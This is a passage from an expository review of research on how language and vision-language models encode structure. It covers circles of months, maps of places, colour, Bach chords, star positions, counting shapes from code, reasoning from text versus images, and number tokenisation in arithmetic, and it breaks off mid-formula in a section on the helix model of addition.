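Suppose that each season's name has an association of 1 with itself, 0.5 with each neighbouring season and 0.2 with the opposite one (the values are invented):

| | winter | spring | summer | autumn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| winter | 1 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
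| spring | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| summer | 0.2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| autumn | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 1 |

To find vectors with these dot products, we look for the matrix's eigenvectors, which are patterns of values that the matrix only stretches or shrinks. One is (1, 0, −1, 0), with 1 for winter and −1 for summer. Multiplying the matrix by this pattern gives (0.8, 0, −0.8, 0), where the first value is 1 − 0.2 and the second is 0.5 − 0.5. This is the original pattern times 0.8, and that factor is called its eigenvalue. The pattern (0, 1, 0, −1), which contrasts spring with autumn, has the same eigenvalue. The other two eigenvectors are (1, 1, 1, 1), with an eigenvalue of 2.2, and (1, −1, 1, −1), with an eigenvalue of 0.2.

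Each pattern supplies one coordinate. We scale the pattern to length 1 and multiply it by the square root of its eigenvalue:

| | Eigenvalue 2.2 | Eigenvalue 0.8 | Eigenvalue 0.8 | Eigenvalue 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| winter | 0.74 | 0.63 | 0 | 0.22 |
| spring | 0.74 | 0 | 0.63 | −0.22 |
| summer | 0.74 | −0.63 | 0 | 0.22 |
| autumn | 0.74 | 0 | −0.63 | −0.22 |

The first coordinate is the same for every season. The middle two place the seasons in order on a circle with a radius of about 0.63. The last raises winter and summer slightly and lowers spring and autumn, which bends the circle into a saddle shape. The dot products come out as required. For example, the dot product of winter and spring is 0.74² − 0.22², or about 0.5.

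The circle appears because each row of the matrix is the row above it shifted by one place. Karkada and colleagues call this translation symmetry. It means that the association between two words depends only on how far apart they are in time or space, and not on where they are. Every matrix with this property has sine and cosine waves as its eigenvectors. For n words spaced evenly around a ring, word number j gets the pair of coordinates

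√(2λₖ/n) cos(2πkj/n) and √(2λₖ/n) sin(2πkj/n)

for each wave that goes round k times, where λₖ is that wave's eigenvalue. If associations fade smoothly with distance, the slowest wave has the largest eigenvalue after the constant one, so the plain circle dominates and faster waves only add smaller bends.

### Months, years and places

Karkada and colleagues counted words in English Wikipedia, about 2.7 billion in all, and found that the association between the names of two months falls roughly exponentially with the gap between them. The gap alone describes the counts well, though only approximately. *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry* (Storan, Tolias and Miolane, 2026) used a much smaller sample of Wikipedia and predicted each pair's association from the average for its gap, with an R² of 0.87.

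The months form the predicted circle both in word embeddings trained on Wikipedia and in the hidden states of Gemma 2 2B when it reads prompts such as "The month of the year is January", although the proof covers only word embeddings. "May" has a single word embedding for both the month and the verb, which puts it out of place, so Karkada and colleagues had to leave it out when they calculated the axes. In Gemma, the context makes clear which word is meant, and the arrangement of the months becomes more circular from layer to layer.

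Years do not form a ring, since 2020 is not followed by 1700, so the waves no longer complete a whole number of cycles and they produce an open curve instead of a circle. In two dimensions the curve is an arc, and in three the faster waves appear as ripples. For places, the waves run across a two-dimensional map. The largest components of the vectors for the 48 contiguous American states vary gradually across the country, much as they do in a model where the association between two states depends only on the distance between their centres.

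These waves explain an earlier finding by Gurnee and Tegmark (2023) in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*. They ran the names of nearly 40,000 places through Llama 2 and trained linear probes to predict each place's latitude and longitude from the hidden state of the name's last token. For the largest model, with 70 billion parameters, the R² was 0.91 on places the probes hadn't been trained on. It was 0.84 for the years historical figures died, but only 0.36 for the locations of places within New York City, many of them obscure. Probes with a hidden layer did barely better than linear ones.

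It may seem odd that a weighted sum can turn waves into a straight scale. But waves can add up to a straight line. For x between −π and π,

x = 2 (sin x − ½ sin 2x + ⅓ sin 3x − …)

The first wave alone gives an R² of 0.61, the first three give 0.83 and the first ten 0.94. A linear probe only has to learn the weights. Karkada and colleagues prove more generally that the error shrinks steadily as the probe receives more components.

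Gurnee and Tegmark worried that their probe had learned the map itself instead of reading it from the model. If the model encoded only which country a place is in, with a separate direction for each country, the probe could score well by assigning every country its average latitude, even though nothing in the model represented latitude. To test this, they trained probes without any places from one country and then applied them to that country. They measured error as the share of other places that the probe put closer to a place's true location than the place itself, which would be 0.5 for random guesses. For the largest model, holding out the country raised this error from 0.07 to 0.16. The probes got the held-out countries' relative positions right, but not their absolute ones. Gurnee and Tegmark call this weak evidence for a real map, because the model could still have yes-or-no features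 for regions that cross borders. The wave theory makes a graded map more plausible, since it predicts components that change gradually from place to place.

There is also some evidence that models use these structures. In the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, Gurnee and Tegmark found a single neuron whose activity tracked the release dates of songs, films and books. They gave the model the beginning of a sentence saying that a certain work "was written in 19", and fixed the neuron at different values. This changed the decade that the model predicted for a song, a film and a book. Karkada and colleagues also cite work by Joshua Engels and others as evidence that models exploit circles in calculations such as finding the month five months after November. (Numbers can lie on circles too.)

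### Taking away the months' associations with one another

A sceptic might say that the model has only memorised a list. People often write the months in order, so the circle may reflect only calendars and tables of dates.

Karkada and colleagues tested this by removing the months' associations with one another. In their abstract, they give the example of removing all sentences in which two months occur together, but in the experiment they edited the table of counts instead. They replaced the frequency of every pair of months with the value expected by chance, which made all 144 associations zero, and left the months' associations with other words unchanged. They then calculated 1,000-dimensional embeddings for a vocabulary of 25,000 words. The months still lay on a circle in the right order, and their dot products closely matched the deleted associations.

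The explanation is that many other words are seasonal as well. "Ski" occurs more often near "December" than near "August", and "beach" does the opposite. Karkada and colleagues treat the time of year as a latent variable, an unobserved quantity that affects how often many words occur. If word i has its peak at time tᵢ, its probability at time t is

P(i | t) = P(i) (1 + g(t − tᵢ))

where g is highest at 0 and averages out to zero over the year. They also assume that, at any given time of year, the occurrence of one word doesn't affect the occurrence of another.

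Suppose a year has two halves, winter and summer. Winter words are 1.5 times as frequent as their average in the winter half and 0.5 times as frequent in the summer half, and summer words are the reverse. Two winter words then occur together (1.5 × 1.5 + 0.5 × 0.5) / 2 = 1.25 times as often as chance would predict, while a winter word and a summer word occur together (1.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 1.5) / 2 = 0.75 times as often. These associations come only from the seasons. If word frequencies vary smoothly over the year instead, the association between two words depends only on the gap between their peaks, and this symmetry produces the circle.

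This also explains the result of the edit. Vectors with as many dimensions as words could in principle reproduce the deleted associations as zeros, but these vectors have only 1,000 dimensions, so they can capture only the strongest patterns in the whole table of 625 million entries. The seasonal pattern is strong because so many words contribute to it, and changing 144 entries hardly affects it. In a smaller test, the twelve months and ten strongly seasonal words were enough to restore the order of the months, but the number words from "one" to "seventeen" were not.

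Deleting the sentences would have been a stronger intervention than editing the counts, because it would also have removed some of the months' associations with words like "snow". But Chiang and others had already tried deletion in a similar experiment in 2020. They removed every sentence that contained both "king" and "queen", and word embeddings could still complete the analogy from one to the other. So the sceptic's explanation is probably wrong for word embeddings. It is reasonable to guess that the same redundancy supports the circles in large language models, but nobody has retrained one on text edited in this way.

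### Chords and stars

In October 2026, Storan and colleagues extended the theory to other kinds of symmetry. A symmetry here is any way of exchanging the words in a set that leaves all their associations the same, such as moving every month forward by one. Mathematicians call a complete collection of such exchanges a group, and each group has its own basic patterns, which take the place of sine and cosine waves. If the associations have the symmetry, these patterns determine the possible coordinates, and the text determines how large each one is.

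A musical example uses the chords in 371 Bach chorales. One can move all 24 major and minor chords up by the same interval, or turn them upside down, which exchanges major and minor. If these changes made no difference to which chords occur near each other, the table of associations would need only 19 distinct numbers instead of 300. Those 19 numbers capture 82% of the variation in the real table, and none of 2,000 random relabellings of the chords captured nearly as much. The theory then predicts that the chords lie on interleaved circles in the order of the circle of fifths, a standard arrangement from music theory. The chord embeddings matched this prediction with an average cosine similarity of 0.98. A small transformer trained on chord sequences had the same structure, with a similarity of 0.91.

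The other example is the night sky. Aleksandr Berdnikov and Yevgeny Liokumovich had found that several language models arrange 188 stars and constellations on something like a sphere. Storan and colleagues reanalysed the hidden states and found that those of five of the seven models follow spherical harmonics, the equivalent of sine waves on a sphere, in the predicted order. They then looked for the source of this structure in text. In four old star-watching guides totalling 131,000 words, objects that are close in the sky tended to be mentioned close together. This pattern was absent from a Wikipedia sample 130 times as large, because words such as constellation names mostly have other meanings there.

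The guides are weaker evidence than they seem, because Storan and colleagues chose them from 24 astronomy books for having word associations that correlated with the true positions. Even so, the resulting embeddings matched the sky much less well than the language model did (0.55 against 0.92). In simulations, 32 to 64 times as much text of the same kind would close this gap. But a large language model may also have been trained on star catalogues, which give each star's coordinates as numerals, and on the latitudes of cities, which are easy to find in print. The statistics of neighbouring words are enough to produce a rough map, but the maps in large models may have several sources.

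### Colour

People write down facts about months and places. Colour is a harder test because people can see that orange is similar to red and seldom mention it. Earlier studies of word embeddings gave reason to doubt that text conveys colour well. In 2015, Dana Rubinstein and others found that word embeddings captured categories, such as whether something is an animal, better than attributes such as colour and size.

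The usual standard of comparison is CIELAB, a colour space with one dimension for lightness, one from green to red and one from blue to yellow. The distance between two colours in this space roughly matches how different they look. In *Can Language Models Encode Perceptual Structure Without Grounding?*, Abdou, Kulmizev and colleagues (2021) used data from 51 Americans who had each named 330 colour chips. For each of the 18 most common colour terms, they averaged the CIELAB positions of the chips that people had given that name. They then compared the similarities between these average positions with the similarities between the terms' vectors in BERT and two related models.

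They reported the agreement as Kendall's τ, which is 1 if two rankings order every pair of items the same way and 0 if they agree and disagree equally often. When the terms occurred in ordinary sentences, BERT's best layer scored 0.26, meaning it agreed with CIELAB in about 63% of comparisons. This is well above chance, since shuffled colours gave no significant match, but it isn't high. Fixed word embeddings scored 0.23, and simple PMI counts scored up to 0.17, so much of the match can be obtained from which words occur together.

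A second method produced far more impressive figures. Abdou and colleagues trained a linear map from term vectors to CIELAB coordinates, and its selectivity, with shuffled colours as the control task, reached 0.76 for BERT. However, they represented each chip by averaging the vectors of the names people gave it, weighted by how many people used each name. A chip that half of them called "blue" and half "green" lay halfway between the two vectors. Even if the 18 terms had arbitrary vectors, a linear map could send each term to its own colour and get the chips in between roughly right. Shuffling the colours doesn't control for this. PMI counts also scored about 0.7 by this method, so I put more weight on the rankings.

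Vectors for warm colours such as yellow and orange matched CIELAB better than those for cool colours. Abdou and colleagues connect this with a finding that people communicate warm colours more efficiently, perhaps because the objects people care about tend to be warm-coloured. Terms that often occur in fixed phrases, such as "Red Army" or "Black Death", matched less well, and terms that describe many different things matched better. How often a term occurs in plain assertions like "The banana is yellow" made no difference.

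People also invent names for colours. In *Perceptual Structure in the Absence of Grounding for LLMs*, Loyola, Marrese-Taylor and Hoyos-Idrobo (2023) collected about 950,000 colours named by visitors to a website, with names from "red pine brown" to "mysterious skyscape". The match between the colours and the models' vectors was low overall and fell further as the names became more subjective or abstract. Yet given a few examples, the same models were surprisingly good at completing comparisons, and could often fill the gap in a sentence such as "Rotten meat red is ___ than ripe red pepper" with "darker". Loyola and colleagues suggest that the models may have learned how descriptions relate without being able to place them in a colour space. But common answers such as "darker" may also be easy to guess.

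In October 2026, Loyola, Marrese-Taylor and Hoyos-Idrobo returned to the question in *Probing the Geometry of Color Representations in Multilingual Language Models*, testing more recent open models from the Gemma 2, Llama 3.1, Mistral and Qwen2.5 families. They measured the alignment between two sets of similarities, with 1 indicating a perfect match. On samples of 122 English descriptions, the best layers scored between 0.20 and 0.26 and the final layers between 0.08 and 0.17. Descriptions with a basic colour term, such as "bright red", scored 0.31 to 0.41, while others, such as "dull teal", scored 0.10 or less. Loyola and colleagues conclude that the models have learned how languages divide up colours and not how colours look.

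In Llama, Mistral and Qwen, the vectors for colour descriptions matched the colours best at layer 0, before any attention has taken place. At that layer, the vector for a description is just the average of its tokens' embeddings, so "dark green" and "light green" are similar because both contain "green". Since both colours are green, the shared word raises the match score even if the vector for "green" is no closer to the vector for "blue" than to the one for "red".

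The low scores are harder to interpret. A property can occupy a few directions in a hidden state and have little effect on the overall similarity of two vectors. Abdou and colleagues found that 30 to 40 dimensions contained nearly all the colour information that their linear map could use. Abstract names also lack a human standard of comparison. A sighted person who reads "garden's darkest night" can't give its CIELAB coordinates either, so a poor match doesn't show that the model fails for lack of sight. Abdou and colleagues also point out that people blind from birth have a good grasp of which colours are similar. They must have learned much of this from language.

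*The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models* (2025) reports a result that favours the models: one of OpenAI's text-embedding models arranges colours in a cycle of hues, as we see them, rather than by wavelength, which would put red and violet at opposite ends.

### The structure of the world or the structure of text

Researchers draw opposite conclusions from such results. Karkada and colleagues treat a colour wheel inside a text-only model as evidence of "a form of perceptual grounding". Loyola and colleagues hold that structure shared across languages can come from the way people talk about colour, without any perceptual grounding. They disagree partly over what "grounding" means. A colour wheel learned from text has no sensorimotor grounding, however accurate it is, but it may have the same structure as our perception.

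The best evidence of where that structure comes from is in cases where the text and the world differ. In the following examples, the vectors reflect the text. The curve of years in the Wikipedia embeddings has kinks at the two world wars, which people have written a great deal about. In GPT-2, the years of the twentieth century are farther apart the more recent they are. The largest component for American states in Gemma 2 separates names of two tokens, like "West Virginia", from the rest, and is unrelated to geography. Gurnee and Tegmark also cite a study by Max Louwerse and Nick Benesh that found the layout of Middle-earth in the text of *The Lord of the Rings*.

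We should expect that, since the model was trained only on text, and it doesn't make the first reading false. The latent-variable account would make little sense if the world played no part. "Ski", "snow" and "December" occur together because it snows in December where many of the writers live. If the seasons were different, the texts would be too, and so would the vectors. Similarly, a historian who reconstructs seventeenth-century winters from diaries produces results about the weather, even though they will have gaps where nobody kept a diary and exaggerations where the diarists exaggerated.

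I think the evidence supports a combination of the two readings. Text carries a good deal of the world's structure, and the vectors reflect that structure along with whatever the text has added or left out. The historian, however, has the advantage of knowing that the diaries are about the weather. The mathematics doesn't require the latent variable to be the time of year. Any cyclic quantity that affects how often words occur would produce the same circle, as would Bach's chords, which don't describe anything. The relabelling objection applies to the circle of months just as it did to their names.

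## Visual encodings and what they add to text

A text-only model learns about colour from the little that people write about it. A vision encoder gets colours, shapes and positions from pixels, so training on images might fill many of the gaps that text leaves. The pixels limit what the encoder can represent, and its training task affects how much of that information it does represent.

### Labels, captions and images alone

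In the simplest training task, people label pictures with classes such as "rectangle" and "trapezium", and the network learns to give each picture's label a high probability. Dosovitskiy and colleagues trained their vision transformer this way. The encoder has to keep whatever separates rectangles from trapeziums, such as the size of the angles, but recording a rectangle's colour or position doesn't lower the loss (the quantity that training reduces). The encoder may still keep these details, because keeping them doesn't raise the loss.

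In 2021, Alec Radford and colleagues at OpenAI replaced the labels with captions. Their model, CLIP, has one encoder for images and another for text. Training moves each image's vector towards the vector of its own caption and away from the other captions in the same batch. If uᵢ is the vector of image i and vᵢ the vector of its caption, both scaled to length 1, the loss for that image is

Lᵢ = −log [exp(uᵢ·vᵢ / τ) / Σⱼ exp(uᵢ·vⱼ / τ)]

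where τ, the temperature, controls how much a small difference in similarity counts. CLIP averages this with a second loss for finding the right image for each caption. This kind of loss is called contrastive.

Suppose a batch contains pictures of a rectangle and a trapezium with their captions, and the temperature τ is 0.1. If the rectangle's picture has a similarity of 0.8 with "a rectangle" and 0.6 with "a trapezium", the right caption gets a probability of 0.88 and the loss is 0.13. Lowering the second similarity to 0.4 raises the probability to 0.98 and reduces the loss to 0.02.

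Suppose the batch contains two rectangles, one at the top left and one at the bottom right, and both are captioned "a rectangle". The captions have the same vector, so each gets a probability of 0.5, and the image-to-caption loss stays at 0.69 for each image whatever the image encoder does. The caption-to-image loss is lowest when both images are equally similar to the caption. The encoder can still record position in directions that don't affect this similarity, but this doesn't reduce the loss.

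Captions seldom give exact positions, angles or sizes, or anything a viewer would take for granted, such as the colour of a banana. The encoder can also ignore details that a caption does mention if it doesn't need them to tell the captions in a batch apart. For example, if a batch has a picture of a dog chasing a cat but none of a cat chasing a dog, the encoder can match the picture to its caption just by recognising the two animals.

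DINOv2, which Maxime Oquab and colleagues at Meta published in 2023, learns from images without labels or captions. Two copies of a network receive different crops of the same picture, and one copy learns to reproduce the other's output. It also learns to predict the other copy's vectors for patches that are hidden in its own crop. If the side of a rectangle runs into a hidden patch, the surrounding vectors have to indicate where the side continues. This self-supervised training rewards much of the detail about shape and layout that captions omit. It also has biases. Exact shades are less useful, for example, because the designers vary the colours of the crops.

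Many vision-language models use an encoder trained first on captions and then on other tasks. Qwen2.5-VL's developers initially trained its encoder with a CLIP-style objective and later trained the encoder, projector and language model together on questions about images. Training on questions about position or number can reward the encoder for capturing details that the captions left out.

### Counting shapes from code

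Shashwat Singh, He He and Tal Linzen ask in *A failure of Imagination* whether visual training changes how a model represents text, in addition to how it represents images. They call a model weakly multimodal if it can answer questions about images but treats text as a text-only model would. A strongly multimodal model would also form vision-like representations of text, and therefore do better on written problems that are easier to solve with a picture.

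The test problems are short Python programs that draw straight lines. The lines form up to eight rectangles and trapeziums, each rotated at random, and the program lists them in a shuffled order. The model has to count the shapes of each kind, and an answer is correct only if both counts are right. In the visual version, the model gets the finished drawing instead of the program. The program fully specifies the drawing, but the answer is much easier to find in the drawing.

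One of the programs includes a line from (1.03, 0.00) to (79.01, 1.54) and another from (79.01, 1.54) to (77.98, 53.53). They share an end point, so they meet. To find the angle between them, we subtract the coordinates to get the directions (77.98, 1.54) and (−1.03, 51.99). Their dot product is about −0.25, practically zero for sides of lengths 78 and 52, so the corner is a right angle and the shape is a rectangle. The same calculation for a corner of the program's other shape gives a cosine of about 0.25, so that shape is a trapezium. A person looking at the drawing can recognize both shapes without this arithmetic.

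To isolate the effect of visual training, Singh, He and Linzen compared language models before and after it, pairing Qwen 2.5 with Qwen 2.5-VL at 72 billion parameters and Mistral Nemo with Pixtral at 12 billion. The models answered the text version immediately, immediately after seeing three solved examples, and after three examples with room to write out their reasoning. In every condition, the vision-trained models did about as well as their text-only counterparts. Both did far worse than the vision-trained models did with the drawing.

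Singh, He and Linzen also tried LLaVA and its language model, Vicuna, but excluded them from the main comparison because LLaVA couldn't do the task even with the drawing. LLaVA answered 6% of the problems correctly from drawings and 7% from code, while Vicuna answered 9% correctly from code.

The models were much better at counting the shapes, and written reasoning helped the largest model a lot with this. They could often follow the end points around a closed loop. They had trouble with the angles, which are needed to tell rectangles from trapeziums because both have four corners.

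Probes gave a similar result. Singh, He and Linzen trained linear probes at six depths to predict the number of rectangles and the number of trapeziums from the average hidden state of the code. In a second test, they used a contrastive loss to train two linear maps into a shared space, one from the language model's hidden states and one from DINOv2's vectors for the drawings. They measured how often a program's vector was closest to that of its own drawing in a batch of 256. Scores were well above those for randomly initialised language models, at least in the middle layers, but the vision-trained models typically did no better than the text-only ones. The second test showed the same pattern with real photographs and captions, and with DINOv2 replaced by SigLIP, an encoder trained with text. Scores were higher overall with SigLIP, which Singh, He and Linzen attribute to its training with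 text.

A hidden state that encodes only the total number of shapes narrows down the number of rectangles and helps match a program with its drawing. The scores above the random baseline therefore don't show that either kind of model represents the shapes visually.

Other work suggests that visual training affects how models handle text, though not always for the better. *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* found a direction that image-trained models relied on for written navigation problems, so the lack of transfer in shape counting may not extend to every spatial task. *Bridging the Missing-Modality Gap* (2026) reports that LLaVA consistently did worse than Vicuna on written exam questions that need no image.

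### Training text states to imitate image states

Perhaps text training had already given the models all the visual structure that they could get from code. Singh, He and Linzen tested this by making two copies of the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-VL. The teacher received a drawing and stayed frozen. The student received the corresponding program and learned to produce the same hidden states as the teacher at the marker that opens the model's reply. The loss was

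L = 1/(Nd) Σₗ |sₗ − tₗ|²

where sₗ and tₗ are the student's and the teacher's hidden states at layer l, scaled to length 1, N is the number of layers and d the number of entries in each state. Neither copy received an instruction to count shapes or any correct counts.

The student then usually did better on the text version than both the original vision-trained model and the original text-only model. The training drawings had at most four shapes, but the gains extended to drawings with up to eight. The gains were modest when the prompt included solved examples. The student also did slightly worse on unrelated tests, falling from 72.5% to 70.1% on MMLU, a collection of exam questions.

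This is good evidence that the original model could have learned to do more with the code. It's weaker evidence that the student visualises anything. The student practised on thousands of programs of the same kind as those in the test, and the teacher's states contained information about the shapes that could have indirectly given it the answers. A student that imitated the states for a written description of the drawing might improve just as much. Singh, He and Linzen describe the method as a proof of concept, tested on one synthetic task and, because of computing costs, with a smaller model than in the main comparison.

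### The same problem in two formats

Models seem to do better on written mathematics problems when they receive them as text rather than as images. In *Do Vision-Language Models Truly Perform Vision Reasoning?*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026) presented equivalent problems as text, as images and as both together. Singh, He and Linzen report in their review of this work that the Qwen models they tested did best with the text alone.

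A model could do worse with an image of text than with the text itself because it misreads the words. *Seeing Isn't Enough* (2026) controls for this by also giving models the text extracted from the image. If a model does as well with the extracted text as with the original text, but worse with the image, misreading can't explain the difference. All the models tested did worse with images, and the paper suggests that image vectors can match text vectors in meaning but still fail to trigger the same reasoning.

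*Reading, Not Thinking* (2026) offers a simpler explanation. Across seven models, it associates most of the loss with shorter chains of reasoning, so the models may be able to solve the problem from an image but stop reasoning too early. The results in *TokenSwap* (2026) fit this explanation. Models trained to reason at length had an average gap of about 10 percentage points between text and mixed image-and-text input, while the gap for other models often exceeded 15.

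The loss also varies widely between models. In *VISTA-Bench* (2026), one model scored 31 points lower when text was shown as an image, while another scored only 0.3 points lower. Ovis2.5-9B lost one point on perception questions but 9.4 on reasoning questions. Several newer models had small gaps, so visual input does not inherently cause a large loss.

In these tests, the image is often a picture of writing, which has few of the advantages of a diagram. Images are more likely to help with ARC, a set of puzzles made of coloured grids. The solver sees a few pairs of grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. A model can receive the grids as pictures or as lists of digits.

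Zhang, Zang and colleagues (2025), in *Think Visually, Reason Textually*, separated finding the rule from applying it. The model first described the rule in words, then used the description to complete the new grid. The table gives the percentage of correct final grids:

| Model | Find from text, apply to text | Find from images, apply to text | Find from images, apply to images |
|---|---|---|---|
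| GPT-4o | 10.5 | 13.5 | 6.25 |
| Gemini 2.5 | 35.25 | 38.75 | 23.75 |
| o4-mini | 42.5 | 45.5 | 25.0 |

(Elsewhere the paper gives Gemini 37.25 and 40.75 in the first two columns, which is the same gain.)

With images, the models were slightly better at finding the rule but much worse at applying it. Symmetries and rotations are easier to notice in a picture than in a list of rows, where a cell can be dozens of tokens away from the cell below it. But when the models had to change individual cells in a picture, they often confused a cell with its neighbours. In text, separate digits keep the cells distinct. Zhang and colleagues therefore had models find the rule from images, apply it in text and then check the result as an image. This raised accuracy by up to 7.25 points for Gemini and 4.5 for o4-mini. These models are from 2024 and 2025, so the comparison between formats is more informative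 than the absolute scores.

In *VAGEN*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found a similar pattern in agents that describe what they see before they act. Ordinary language worked well for general tasks, but manipulating objects precisely required exact coordinates.

Models can also follow reasoning presented as an image. In *Optical Reasoning*, Bian, Cheng and colleagues (2026) gave five models ready-made solution steps, mostly from existing datasets, either as text or as a typeset picture. GPT-5.1 averaged 77.2% with text and 78.1% with pictures that took up about as many tokens. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored nearly as well with pictures a fifth of that size as with text. Some scores fell with pictures, including GPT-5.1's on one set of mathematics problems, which dropped from 68% to 59%. Still, the results suggest that the gap in written mathematics has more to do with producing the steps than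 with reading them.

### Looking at one thing after another

Some visual tasks require several looks. People recognise up to about four objects at a glance but count larger groups one by one, and they take longer to compare two shapes when one is rotated further from the other. *Visual serial processing deficits explain divergences in human and VLM reasoning* (Budny, Ghods and colleagues, 2025) tests whether vision-language models fail on tasks where people need this extra time.

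People and AI models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, did three tasks: finding the one picture out of six that breaks a geometric rule, counting up to eight shapes, and deciding whether two rotated characters are the same or mirror images. The models were least accurate where people were slowest. The correlation between human reaction time and model accuracy was −0.73 across geometric rules and −0.88 across angles of rotation.

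A slow human response can have many causes, so the correlations alone don't show that the models lack step-by-step vision. The counting task provides better evidence. When shapes overlapped, giving each a different colour helped the models but not the people. Budny and colleagues suggest that colours let a model list the shapes in words, such as "the red one" and "the blue one". Models trained to reason reached 99.7% when the shapes were separate and differently coloured, but this training didn't significantly improve results when they overlapped. Tools for cropping and rotating images made OpenAI's o3 nearly perfect at mental rotation but didn't help with overlapping shapes.

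So these models could work through a scene in steps if words or tools could isolate its parts. The encoder may also have failed on the overlapping shapes, in which case looking at them one by one would not help. Budny and colleagues cite Rahmanzadehgervi and others, who report that encoders contain enough information for several such tasks but the language models fail to extract it. *VLMs have Tunnel Vision* (2025) cites similar evidence. But a classifier that succeeds on the encoder's vectors may, like any probe, have computed part of the answer itself.

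A language model can also ignore an image because it has already learned an answer. In *Do VLMs Perceive or Recall?* (2026), many models gave the same response to a classic visual illusion even after the experimenters altered the picture. A model trained on text about two lines that look unequal but are equal can repeat "equal" without comparing the lines in the image. The paper attributes this to low image resolution and weak links between vision and language as well as remembered answers, so the test doesn't isolate the language model's contribution.

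*Vision-Language Models Fail to Generalize Across Modalities* attributes failures like these to image and text representations that no linear map can align, and says larger models probably won't fix this. But the mismatch may not be permanent. In the shape-counting experiment, training changed all the student's layers, not just a linear map, and its hidden states for code became easier to match with images.

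### Pictures in a chain of reasoning

People often solve spatial problems by imagining the intermediate steps, and some models can now generate images as they reason. *MentisOculi* (Zeller, Wiedemer and colleagues, 2026) tests whether generating these images helps models solve such problems. Its five tasks include folding paper, fitting shapes into an outline, and Rush Hour, a puzzle in which the solver moves cars so that a red one can leave a crowded car park. The cars stand at odd angles, so a short list of grid squares can't describe their positions.

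Generated images did not consistently help the models. The version of Gemini 3 Pro that draws pictures as it reasons did no better than the version that writes only text. Errors in the drawings accumulated from step to step. When Zeller and colleagues supplied correct drawings instead, accuracy rose, but on most tasks the models still did not use them well.

Gemini 3 and GPT-5.1 could do the reasoning that Rush Hour requires. When given each car's coordinates, size and direction as text, they did about as well as five PhD students who had solved the puzzles from pictures. People would find the text version much harder than the picture. But both models date from late 2025, and newer ones may handle images better.

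Instead of drawing an image, other systems feed generated vectors, called latent visual tokens, back into the model. *What's Holding Back Latent Visual Reasoning?* (2026) replaced these tokens in four systems with uninformative ones. For every model and dataset, at least one kind of replacement kept accuracy within two points of the original. *Imagination Helps Visual Reasoning, But Not Yet in Latent Space* (2026) likewise found that the tokens hardly helped. In several settings of *Beyond Visual Memory* (2026), keeping only the markers before and after the tokens preserved 78 to 100% of the improvement. The markers may work by changing when and where the model attends to the original image, in which case the tokens needn't contain a picture.

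Zha, Wang and colleagues (2026) report an exception. They added a small network to the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-VL and trained it to predict the encoder's vectors for the next picture, for instance a shape after a quarter turn. Only then did they train the language model, together with the added network, to reason with these predictions. The vision encoder stayed frozen throughout. Each test question showed a rotation of one shape and asked which of four pictures showed the same rotation of another. Fine-tuning on text alone gave 48.25% on shapes like those in training, and the new system reached 87.5%. Zha and colleagues then altered the predicted vectors:

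| Predicted vectors | Familiar kinds of shape | New kinds of shape |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 87.5% | 75.0% |
| Shuffled | 81.5% | 72.6% |
| Replaced with random vectors | 23.5% | 20.8% |
| Replaced with zeros | 14.0% | 15.4% |

The model depends on receiving suitable vectors at this point. By contrast, a version that converted its predictions into pixels scored only 47.25%, and replacing those pixels with a blank white image made no real difference.

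It is less clear whether the model uses the vectors as pictures of the rotated shape. Guessing would give 25%, so the zeros did more than remove information and probably disrupted the model, which had never received such input in training. On new kinds of shape, the predicted vectors were closest to the right picture in only 53% of cases. The model answered 79% of those questions correctly, but it also answered 70% correctly when the closest picture was the wrong one. This might be partly because a wrong match can still resemble the right picture. A more specific test would be to insert the vectors predicted for a different rotation and check whether the model chooses the answer that fits them.

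## Encodings of numbers and formal mathematics

A person can see a red square or seven apples, but not the number seven itself. Numbers are therefore a good test case for whether relations among symbols can be enough for a concept. A language model receives most of its information about numbers as numerals, which the tokeniser has cut into pieces.

### How the cuts affect arithmetic

GPT-3's tokeniser had a separate token for whichever strings of digits were common enough in its training text, so 710 might have one while 711 did not. For GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, OpenAI switched to groups of three digits, starting from the left. Singh and Strouse (2024), in *Tokenization counts*, tested how this affects addition. One of their examples is 8302080 + 3529456 = 11831536:

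| Grouping | First number | Second number | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| From the left | 830 208 0 | 352 945 6 | 118 315 36 |
| From the right | 8 302 080 | 3 529 456 | 11 831 536 |

Consider 8,302,080 + 3,529,456 = 11,831,536. If the digits are grouped in threes from the left, the first group of each addend ("830" and "352") is in units of ten thousand, but the first group of the sum ("118") is in units of a hundred thousand, so the model can't find a group in the sum by adding the groups in the same position. If they are grouped from the right, it can: 080 + 456 = 536, 302 + 529 = 831 and 8 + 3 = 11.

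Singh and Strouse used commas to make the models group digits in threes from the right. In the March 2023 versions, accuracy on addition rose from 75.6% to 97.8% for GPT-3.5 and from 84.4% to 98.9% for GPT-4. Other separators, such as #, worked about as well, but extra tokens that left the grouping unchanged did not help. When the sum had more digits than either number, GPT-3.5 with its usual left-to-right grouping was right only 8.25% of the time. Its wrong answers almost always had the first three digits right and the fourth wrong. This regularity suggests that the errors come from a flawed procedure rather than a vague memory of similar sums.

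How numbers are split into tokens matters in the answer as well as in the question. *When Tokenization is Secretly Output Supervision* describes small transformers that learned three-digit addition with every combination of single-digit and whole-number tokens for input and output. Models that produced the sum one digit at a time learned quickly and reliably, however the question was tokenised. Models that had to produce it as one token had more trouble. Probes at the equals sign found only the first digit of the answer in the digit-by-digit models, but all three digits in the others. Two models can therefore differ in what they encode about a sum because one has to produce more of it at once.

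### The helix model

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, avoided the problem of split numerals by studying sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 in models that have a single token for each of these numbers. GPT-J answered 80.5% of the sums correctly, Pythia-6.9B 77.2% and Llama 3.1 8B 98.0%. They concentrated on GPT-J because it has simpler layers.

They propose that the hidden state for a number a is approximately

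h(a) = C · [a, cos(2πa/T), sin(2πa/T) for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100]

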